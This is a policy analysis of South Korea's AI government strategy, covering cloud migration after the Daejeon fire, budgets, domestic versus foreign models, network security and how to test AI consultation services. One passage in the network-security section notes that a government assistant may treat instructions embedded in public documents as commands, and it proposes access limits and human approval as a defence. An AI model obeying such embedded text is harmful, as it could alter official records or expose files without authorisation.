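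The first 50 systems to move are also the easy ones. *공공 정보시스템 민간 클라우드로 옮긴다…정부, 50개부터 전환* (한, 2026) lists the audit board's website and an education ministry digital library among them. If the ministry moves another 250 in 2027, as ETNews reports it might, about 390 of Daejeon's 693 systems will be left for the last three years, including most of those that are old, secret or tightly connected to other systems.

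*내년 범정부 IT 인프라 대전환…클라우드·이중화에 예산 집중* (한, 2026) reports that the ministry's 2027 budget proposal includes 54.8 billion won for private-cloud migration and 271.6 billion for backup sites. Replacing and adding equipment would take another 773.2 billion, bringing the total to about 1.1 trillion won. If the ministry counts all of this as part of the 1.47 trillion for AI democratic government, which seems likely, three-quarters of that budget would pay for ordinary computing. That is probably the right priority after the Daejeon data center fire.

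The government has made more modest changes to who runs the systems. On 1 October 2026 the Interior Ministry ended the service's semi-independent status to bring it closer to policy-makers. A member of the task force had wanted a single digital-government office under the prime minister or the science minister. The Interior Ministry, which would have lost powers to such an office, argued for reviewing spending and security standards first.

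### What AI needs that a website doesn't

Unlike a website, which can show everyone the same page, an assistant has to find the rule that applies to one person, often in a document that officials formatted for printing. Korean guidance is full of tables with merged cells. A reader can see that a figure applies to three-person households, but software that extracts the text may get the figure without its label. In August 2026, two days before Yun's report to the Cabinet, the ministry announced that it would adopt "AI-friendly documents" throughout.

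Some rules should become programs. Suppose a child-minding subsidy is open to households with a ratio below 120%, where:

ratio = household income / median income for that household size and year

In a hypothetical example, a family of three earns 6.2 million won a month, and the median income for a family that size rises from 5 million won last year to 5.35 million this year. The family's income is 124% of last year's median, which is too high to qualify, but 116% of this year's, which is low enough. An ordinary program can do this calculation correctly every time, while the language model collects the facts and explains the result. But somebody has to enter the new median every January and test the program before the public uses it.

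The family's income is harder to determine than the median. The tax office may have last year's earnings, the health insurer a more recent figure, and the welfare office its own definition of a household. South Korea can match these records easily because every citizen has a resident registration number. Since December 2021, people have also been able to ask one agency to send their records to another organisation. This lets an assistant collect only what an application needs, within the privacy rules, without the state building a single large database.

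안 reports that the government has promised to open 100 core public datasets by the end of 2026, but doesn't list them. An assistant can use open datasets to find the nearest clinic or look up crop prices, and companies can use them too. They can't contain a family's income, so they won't show whether the mother in the earlier example qualifies for child-minding. The national AI plan drafted in December 2025 would also open up court decisions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Leap Action Plan Announced*. That would make it easier to catch rulings that an AI has invented.

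The shared government AI platform, which already supplies On-AI's models, spares each agency from buying its own graphics processors. A rough estimate of how many a service needs is:

processors = users at once × words per second for each / words per second per processor

If 1,000 taxpayers are talking to an assistant and each needs three words a second, the service must produce 3,000 words a second. Five processors would be enough if each produced 600 words a second. A much larger model might produce only 60 on the same processor, so the service would need 50 processors. These speeds are assumptions, but they show why a better model can cost far more to run.

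Sharing processors helps because agencies' demand peaks at different times. Tax questions surge in January and May, while wildfire forecasts matter most in spring. Private clouds are more flexible still, because agencies can rent capacity for a few weeks. 최 (2026), in *[ET시선] 공공 클라우드 전환, 보안·개방 해법 찾아야*, gives this flexibility as one reason to leave government-built centres. But if every agency's AI depends on one platform, a failure there will stop all of it. To avoid repeating the mistake the government made at Daejeon, the platform needs to run in at least two places.

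### Korean or foreign models

An agency can use a foreign model without sending documents abroad by downloading an open-weight one and running it on a server in Korea. Most of the strongest models can't be downloaded, because their developers keep them on their own or partners' computers.

The first argument for national control is security of supply. At a press conference in July 2026, Bae, the science minister, predicted that governments would tighten control of the most advanced models, which he compared to nuclear weapons. Lee (2026), in *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year*, reports Bae's view that the United States has moved from open models towards closed ones and that China might follow. If a ministry had built its welfare service on a foreign model, a foreign government's decision could cut off its access. American law also lets courts order US companies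 to hand over data they control, even if they store it in Korea.

A downloaded model avoids much of this risk. Nobody can switch off a copy on a Korean server, although its developer may stop releasing newer versions.

However, weaker models give the public more wrong answers. Bae put AI for All at 90% of the level of paid foreign services. If that meant accuracy, and the best model answered 98 questions in 100 correctly, the Korean one would answer about 88 correctly, and wrong answers would rise from 2 to about 12. The ministry would have to test how much official text narrows that gap.

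Catching up would be expensive. According to Bae, Korean developers receive state support equivalent to 500 to 735 graphics processors. A model comparable to Mythos, the American company Anthropic's restricted-access system, would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin processors. The hardware alone would cost roughly 3.5 trillion won, more than twice the Interior Ministry's entire 2027 budget proposal for AI democratic government. As of July, the government had not decided whether to pay for it.

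Agencies should choose a model based on the data it will handle. For questions about published rules, they should use whichever model makes the fewest mistakes on a Korean test, wherever it comes from. For tax and welfare records, they should prefer a model running in Korea under Korean control, even if its quality is somewhat lower. In both cases, they should keep a second model from the shared platform ready and test it regularly.

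Similarly, the Committee would have agencies keep classified data in government centres and move sensitive and open data to private clouds. There is still a dispute over which companies can supply those clouds. ETNews reported in April 2026 that the National Intelligence Service is taking over all security certification for public-sector clouds, which it had shared with the Science Ministry. The Service also plans to let suppliers put the control plane, the software that manages a cloud's servers and access, outside Korea, which would help foreign suppliers. Korean companies told ZDNet Korea that they don't oppose foreign competition itself but fear unfair treatment because they built their services to meet the old standards.

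Their complaint is partly commercial, but a control plane abroad creates a practical risk. A broken connection could stop Korean staff from managing the servers in Seoul, even if the data on them is safe.

### Opening the government's networks

For years most South Korean officials have worked on an internal network cut off from the internet, often with a second computer for going online. The separation makes it harder for outsiders to reach government files, but it also prevents officials from using online AI models on that network.

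The intelligence service published a more flexible system, the National Network Security Framework, in 2025. Agencies sort information into the same three classes, classified, sensitive and open, and protect each class accordingly. An official could use an online model to summarise a public report but not a secret one. The Committee gave the intelligence service until November 2026 to produce a guide to sorting data into these classes. Without clear guidance, cautious officials will treat everything as sensitive, while those in a hurry may treat too much as open.

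Network separation had not kept all intruders out. In October 2025 the government disclosed that intruders had been able to enter its internal network and read documents in Onnara from September 2022 until July 2025. The government strengthened its login checks. The breach went unnoticed for nearly three years, which weakens the argument that the old arrangement was safe enough to leave alone.

Opening the networks still carries security risks. An intruder could ask a government assistant to find the interesting files instead of having to search through thousands. The assistant should have access only to what the official using it is allowed to see, and the agency should investigate unusual requests. Documents from the public create another risk, because an AI may treat text inside them as an instruction. An assistant that reads those documents shouldn't be able to change official records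 without a person's approval.

Bae also announced in July that the government would train existing AI models on security data to look for weaknesses in software. The ministry aimed to use the trained models in the public sector before the end of 2026, then consider offering them to companies. This is a good use of AI, since attackers can search for the same weaknesses.

But finding a weakness helps only if somebody fixes it, and officials may hesitate to repair a live system for fear of breaking it. In July, the Interior Ministry partly addressed this by exempting officials from liability if an emergency security patch causes an outage. Agencies will also need enough engineers to fix the long list of faults that a more powerful scanner will produce.

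### One request and the systems behind it

Suppose the mother who asked about child-minding now wants to apply. The table assumes that the AI national secretary works as announced and sends her application through Bokjiro.

| Step | What it depends on | If that system stops |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She opens the assistant | Government24 or a private app | She can't ask there, though a phone line might still work |
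| The assistant writes a reply | An AI model and its processors | Ordinary menus might still work |
| It looks up the rules | A store of official text | It should decline; a model answering from memory may give last year's rules |
| She proves who she is | Mobile ID | She can read the advice but not apply online |
| It collects her details | Resident registration and income records | She has to find the documents herself, or wait |
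| It submits the form | Bokjiro | The application waits, and she may miss a deadline |
| An official decides | The local office's welfare system | The decision waits |

The 2025 fire affected several of these steps at different times. Government24 was back within three days, according to W.Media's *South Korea DC fire spotlights need for battery safety, disaster recovery* (2025). Financial News' *[fn Editorial] Backup Activation Delayed Due to Budget Shortage* (2025) describes a notice on 28 September barring visitors from entering the government complex in Seoul with mobile ID. Data sources took longer to recover, and two weeks after the fire the national statistics ministry had restored only 9 of its 16 public systems.

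Even without a disaster, a long chain fails more often than its parts. If each of the seven systems works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the share of time when all of them work is:

0.999⁷ ≈ 99.3%

One such system would be down for about 9 hours a year, and the whole chain for about 61. If several of the systems share a building, one fire can stop them together.

The whole service is restored only when its slowest system recovers. Government24 could meet its one-hour target and the assistant could be working again while Bokjiro was still down, since an A2 system is allowed up to 12 hours. The mother would get good advice but couldn't act on it until Bokjiro was back. The published examples for each grade don't include the shared AI platform, so it isn't clear how soon the assistant itself should be restored.

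The government now requires agencies with backup systems to hold a realistic recovery drill at least once a year. In its drills, Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state company that runs the country's reactors, cuts the power to its headquarters without warning and switches to its backup centre. The Interior Ministry could run a similar test with the mother's application before the AI national secretary opens, turning off one system at a time and checking that the assistant tells her what has stopped instead of giving her an unreliable answer.

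## Who is responsible for delivery, and how will success be judged?

The Interior Ministry wrote the strategy but can't deliver it alone, because other ministries are in charge of the tax, welfare and farming rules that the AI consultation services will have to explain. Hwang Gyu-cheol's AI government office handles the Interior Ministry's share, and four other bodies are involved in the rest.

| Body | Job | Leverage over a slow ministry |
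| --- | --- | --- |
| Interior Ministry's AI government office | Runs the strategy, Government24, On-AI and the AI Champion programme | A legal duty to coordinate digital government; its ministry also manages agencies' staff numbers |
| Science Ministry | Leads national AI policy and AI for All | Computing power and project money |
| Unit for public AI services, inside the Science Ministry | Designs, builds and tests AI services for the rest of government | Developers it can lend |
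| National AI Strategy Committee | Sets the national direction and coordinates ministries | The president's attention |
| Council of chief AI officers | Brings together officials responsible for AI in 42 agencies | A chair who works for the president |

The unit for public AI services, created in September 2026, is the newest of these. *정부 개발자 조직 '국민AI서비스혁신추진단' 9월 출범* (박, 2026) describes a staff of 61: 26 developers from the private sector, 16 AI Champions, 13 other officials and 6 experts from related agencies. Bae, the science minister, told the Cabinet that the unit would work like a start-up inside the government. An outsider on a fixed-term contract will lead it, and the government wants to relax pay rules to attract good developers.

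The unit is modelled on Britain's Government Digital Service (GDS), which built GOV.UK Chat. But GDS also sets the standards that British departments' online services must meet, while in South Korea the Interior Ministry keeps that power. The unit also has a weak legal basis, because a later prime minister could withdraw the 30 July prime minister's directive it rests on without the National Assembly's approval.

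### Where the duties overlap

The unit will design, develop, test and improve AI services across the government. These are nearly the same tasks the Interior Ministry had promised to help with a year earlier. BizHankook's *Beyond E-Government to AI Government* reported that the ministry would help central and local government plan, develop, operate and upgrade AI services.

A district office that wants an AI tool for handling complaints could now try the Interior Ministry's support centre, the Science Ministry's unit or the AI Government Lab. Officials therefore have to work out which body to ask, much as citizens have to work out which "24" site to use.

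Some overlap is useful because the Interior Ministry knows how offices work, the unit can hire people who would never sit a civil service exam, and either team can carry on if the other fails. But suppose an assistant gives last year's income limit to the mother who asked about child-minding. The ministry that owns the rule may have published the new figure late, the Interior Ministry may have failed to pass it on, or the company running AI for All may have kept an old copy. Each could reasonably blame the others. The simplest remedy is to make one official per service responsible for getting wrong answers corrected, whoever caused them.

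Lee Hae-min, the president's senior secretary for AI since 1 September, argued at the fifth meeting of the council of chief AI officers on 2 October that barriers between ministries slow even good policies. Lee promised to solve problems instead of only listening to each ministry's report (박, 2026, *이해민 AI수석 “부처 간 칸막이 없애야”…CAIO협의회 첫 주재*). The council had just expanded from 28 agencies to 42 by admitting agencies headed by vice-ministers, such as the personnel and legislation ministries.

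At that meeting the Interior Ministry reported on a government-wide data pipeline and asked the other ministries to cooperate, because they hold the data. A year earlier, Oh Cheolho, a professor of public administration, had warned in Asia Business Daily that each ministry keeps data in its own format, which stops AI from analysing data across ministries.

The main barrier to using data may be that institutions don't know which datasets exist. The 13 Korean public institutions that the OECD surveyed for its *Digital Government Review of Korea* cited this obstacle most often, followed by access procedures and incompatible systems. Few cited the law. The OECD recommends an internal catalogue of every agency's data, which would cost less than setting up another committee.

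The National AI Strategy Committee could settle disputes between ministries, but it has other priorities. At its first-anniversary meeting in September, its vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, promised results that people could feel in areas such as tax and public enquiries. 박 reports that the Committee also wants to make South Korea an indispensable part of the world's AI supply chain. It will probably have little time for disputes over matters such as who updates a benefits table.

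### Tasks, starter projects and a support centre

The government chose its 30 core tasks from public services, government efficiency and disaster safety, favouring urgent tasks that were expected to have a large effect. 최 of ETNews describes them as the first step towards using AI in every area of government policy by 2030.

The 30 tasks vary greatly in size, so a count of finished tasks will mean little unless the government also names them. One task connects AI Government24 and the AI national secretary to private companies' AI agents. Another covers the whole of national tax administration, from online filing to catching evaders.

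The 12 starter projects fund early work in central ministries and local governments. Their Korean name, 마중물, means the water used to prime a pump. The support centre for public AI projects, which opened in April 2026, supports both the tasks and the starter projects. Small counties probably need it most, since they may have nobody who can judge a supplier's offer. The centre's value will depend on whether it can tell a county that a project is a bad idea, and it will have little reason to do so if it has to show how many projects it supported.

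### The money

강 breaks down the 2027 budget proposal by programme, and most of the 2026 figures below follow from the increases in the same article.

| Programme | 2026, billion won | 2027 proposal, billion won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI platform for public enquiries and applications | 1.8 | 20.3 |
| Benefits Notifier | about 5.6 | 7.0 |
| AI for officials' work, including On-AI | about 19 | 54.2 |
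| Backup sites | about 252 | 271.6 |
| Moving systems to private clouds | New in 2027 | 54.8 |
| All AI democratic government | about 1,266 | 1,469.6 |

A citizen or official would recognise only the first three rows as AI. Together they come to 81.5 billion won, or about 5.5% of the total. Funding for the enquiries platform rises eleven-fold as the ministry moves from planning it in 2026 to building it.

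The table has no line for the five consultation services. Agencies such as the National Tax Service will probably pay for much of the work from their own budgets, so the 1.47 trillion won is unlikely to be the full cost of the strategy.

강 put the increase in the 2027 proposal at 16.1%, but the proposal is 70% above the 2026 figure that BizHankook reported in September 2025. That figure was 864.9 billion won for "AI democratic government and informatization", about 400 billion won less than the base 강's percentage implies. The data centre burned a few days after the article, and the Assembly may then have added money for repairs. Alternatively, the ministry may have changed what it counts.

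The Science Ministry has far more to spend. It proposed a 2027 budget of 29.6 trillion won, with AI investment up 84.3% (김, 2026, *과기정통부 역대 최대 규모 2027년 예산안 발표*). Much of that money is for research, but the size of the budget helps explain why the new unit is in that ministry.

The National Assembly passed the state budget on 2 December 2026, by 181 votes to 34 with 36 abstentions. It cut 6.2 trillion won from the government's plan and added 10.3 trillion, for a total of 825 trillion (조, 2026, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*). The Interior Ministry's share is 86.3 trillion won, about 1.6 trillion more than it had proposed (김, 2026, *행안부 내년 예산 86조2971억원 확정*).

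That extra money is weak evidence of support for AI. Local shopping vouchers, which the final budget more than doubles, probably account for at least half of it. The 1.4696 trillion won was only a proposal, so the final amount may differ. Kim Joon-hyung, floor leader of the small Rebuilding Korea Party, complained that lawmakers had settled contested items in a meeting with no minutes. If they changed an AI programme there, the public will have trouble finding out why.

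### What the OECD found

The OECD's review is the fullest outside assessment of Korean digital government, but it does not assess the strategy. Park, Emilsson and Olsen wrote it at the Korean government's request. They drew on the OECD's survey of the 13 institutions, interviews, documents, a questionnaire to governments, the OECD's 2023 index and a fact-finding visit. Officials from New Zealand and Britain joined the visit as peers in June 2024, more than two years before Yun's report to the Cabinet.

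Eight of the 13 institutions were using AI in their internal work, and eight in services and policy-making. None used it for procurement, managing money or preventing fraud. The OECD found AI projects elsewhere in the government, including a procurement tool that cut document preparation time by 70% and a flood-warning network that grew from 75 monitoring points to 223. These are respectable achievements, but neither figure measures whether agencies bought better software or fewer drivers were caught in floods.

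Most of the institutions used data to track their day-to-day operations, but only a minority used it to find out whether a policy had worked.

On AI, the OECD's main recommendations were to:

- Make clear who is responsible for what, with one central mechanism to align strategies, guidance and spending.
- Assess AI projects before, during and after their introduction, using a common method.
- Test tools and copy the good ones across government.
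- Give smaller public bodies access to shared computing power and data.
- Publish a compulsory, regularly updated list of the government's AI systems.

South Korea has made progress on the third and fourth through the AI Government Lab and the shared AI platform. The wider council is a modest step towards the first. The common method of assessment matters most for judging the strategy, but 최 of Financial News found that it is still missing.

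The OECD also warned that frequent changes in political priorities can disrupt digital projects. Lee Jae Myung's single five-year term ends in June 2030. The deadlines for training 20,000 officials and for using AI across all government policy are also in 2030, so his successor may have to explain any shortfall.

### A high score for readiness

South Korea scored 0.89 out of 1 for government AI, one component of the OECD's 2023 Digital Government Index. The average was 0.53, and South Korea came first among 33 countries. Its overall score was 0.935, against an average of 0.605, according to Global Government Forum's *South Korea tops OECD Digital Government Index* (2024).

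A government earns points on the AI component for having a strategy, consulting people about it, setting up oversight bodies and adopting rules on transparency. The component also covers how far the government uses AI, but not whether citizens get correct answers to questions about, for example, their pensions. The data for the 2023 index stop at the end of October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 0.89 score reflects a government with little experience of the kind of AI on which the strategy depends.

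South Korea scored 0.95 overall in the 2025 edition of the OECD index, against an average of 0.70. The OECD says the index covers the foundations for digital government, not how far particular services have gone digital. It is a limited guide even to those foundations, because South Korea's high score covers 2023 and 2024, when the Daejeon data centre had batteries beside its servers and no second site ready to take over.

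South Korea's score can rise by only 0.05 more, so its services could become much better or much worse without changing it much. The OECD's written comments are more useful because they identify a weakness in how the government tests digital services before launch. This weakness matters because the government is about to open five AI consultation services.

### Was the plan too vague?

정 criticized the July draft as abstract, citing phrases such as "warm, inclusive administration" and a promise of a workplace where officials work only for the people. The criticism was slightly unfair, since 안 reported two numerical promises from the same meeting. The prime minister's policy coordination office said the final version would contain more specific tasks, and the August report can be checked against that statement.

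| Idea in July | Commitment by August | Date or number | Still missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell people about benefits before they ask | AI consultation in five fields; AI national secretary | 2027 | A month, an accuracy standard and the number of people who should gain |
| Reflect citizens' views closely in policy | Square for Everyone | None | A launch date and a duty to reply |
| Free officials from needless work | On-AI; AI specialists | 47 agencies by the end of 2026; 20,000 people | Hours saved or faster decisions |
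| Open government information for AI to use | Public datasets | 100 by the end of 2026, promised in July | A list of the datasets |

The August version was an improvement because people can now check whether a service opened in 2027. But nearly all its numbers cover what the government will supply. It sets no date or number for the democracy part of the plan or for the AI impact assessment.

### Activity and benefit

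The same imbalance runs through the targets that ministries have published separately.

| Target | Due | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On-AI in 47 central agencies | End of 2026 | Activity: installations |
| 100 core public datasets | End of 2026 | Activity: releases |
| AI consultation in five fields | From 2027 | Activity: launches |
| More than 1,000 extra benefits in the Benefits Notifier | 2027 | Activity: coverage |
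| 20,000 AI Champions | 2030 | Activity: certificates |
| 80% accuracy in finding supporting documents, for one officials' tool | 2027 | Quality of the tool |
| At least 30% less processing time for reviews at the personnel ministry | Not announced | Benefit: speed |
| Most important systems running again within an hour of a failure | Not announced | Benefit: reliability |

Counts of activity have their uses. They are cheap to check, a ministry can control them, and nobody benefits from a service that never opens. They become a problem when they are all that anyone reports. The Benefits Notifier could add 1,000 benefits and send millions of messages without a single extra family claiming anything. A better measure is take-up:

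take-up = people who receive a benefit / people entitled to it

If 100,000 households qualify for a benefit and 70,000 receive it, take-up is 70%. The ministry could announce a target of 80% within two years. The number of households that qualify is hard to estimate, because the state doesn't know everyone's circumstances, but a survey of a few thousand households would give a usable figure.

The choice of measure also affects how ministries behave, because the policy coordination office grades central agencies' performance every year. An agency graded on installing On-AI will install it, perhaps only at the end of December. Grading the agency on how quickly people get a decision would instead give it a reason to find out whether On-AI helps and to fix other causes of delay.

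### A fair test of AI consultation

No ministry has announced how it will judge the five consultation services. A fair test would compare people who ask the AI with people who ask a human, and follow both groups until they have filed the return, treated the crop or received the benefit.

The first step is to record how many callers get through on each agency's existing phone line, how long they wait and how many answers are right. After the launch, an outside team would draw a random sample of questions put to the AI and to staff. Experts would mark transcripts of the answers without knowing whether the AI or staff gave them. They should count a refusal as a failure to help, or an agency could raise its accuracy by declining hard questions.

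The sample needn't be enormous. If the AI gets 90% of 400 questions right, the margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400) ≈ 0.03

The true figure is probably between 87% and 93%. Four hundred questions in each of the five fields would be enough to identify a bad service, but not to count rare and dangerous mistakes, which need a separate search.

Whether the service is worth having depends on how many people it reaches as well as how accurate it is. Suppose 1,000 people call a tax line in May. Consultants reach 600 of them and answer 95% correctly, which gives 570 right answers and 30 wrong ones. An AI service reaches 980 and answers 90% correctly, which gives 882 right answers and 98 wrong ones. The AI service gives 312 more right answers and 68 more wrong ones, or about 4.6 extra right answers for each extra wrong one.

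That may well be a good trade for filing deadlines, but it would be a terrible one for questions about whether two medicines are safe together, because someone who gets no answer can still ask a pharmacist. The ministry should therefore set a separate standard for each field before seeing the results, along with the error rate at which it would take the service down.

People who choose the AI will probably be younger than those who wait for a consultant, and they may ask easier questions. To make the comparison fair, an agency could offer the AI first to a random half of its callers and let anyone switch between the AI and a consultant. Three months later, with the callers' permission, the agency would check who had applied for a benefit, who had received it and who had paid a penalty after following bad advice. It would publish separate results for people over 75 and people using a second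 language, because a good average can hide poor results for these groups.

The state auditors who investigated the data-centre fire would be a better choice to run this than the AI government office, which has an interest in the launch looking successful. They would need to start soon, because the services are due from 2027, the income tax rush comes in May, and nobody can measure how well the old system handles calls once the new one has replaced it.
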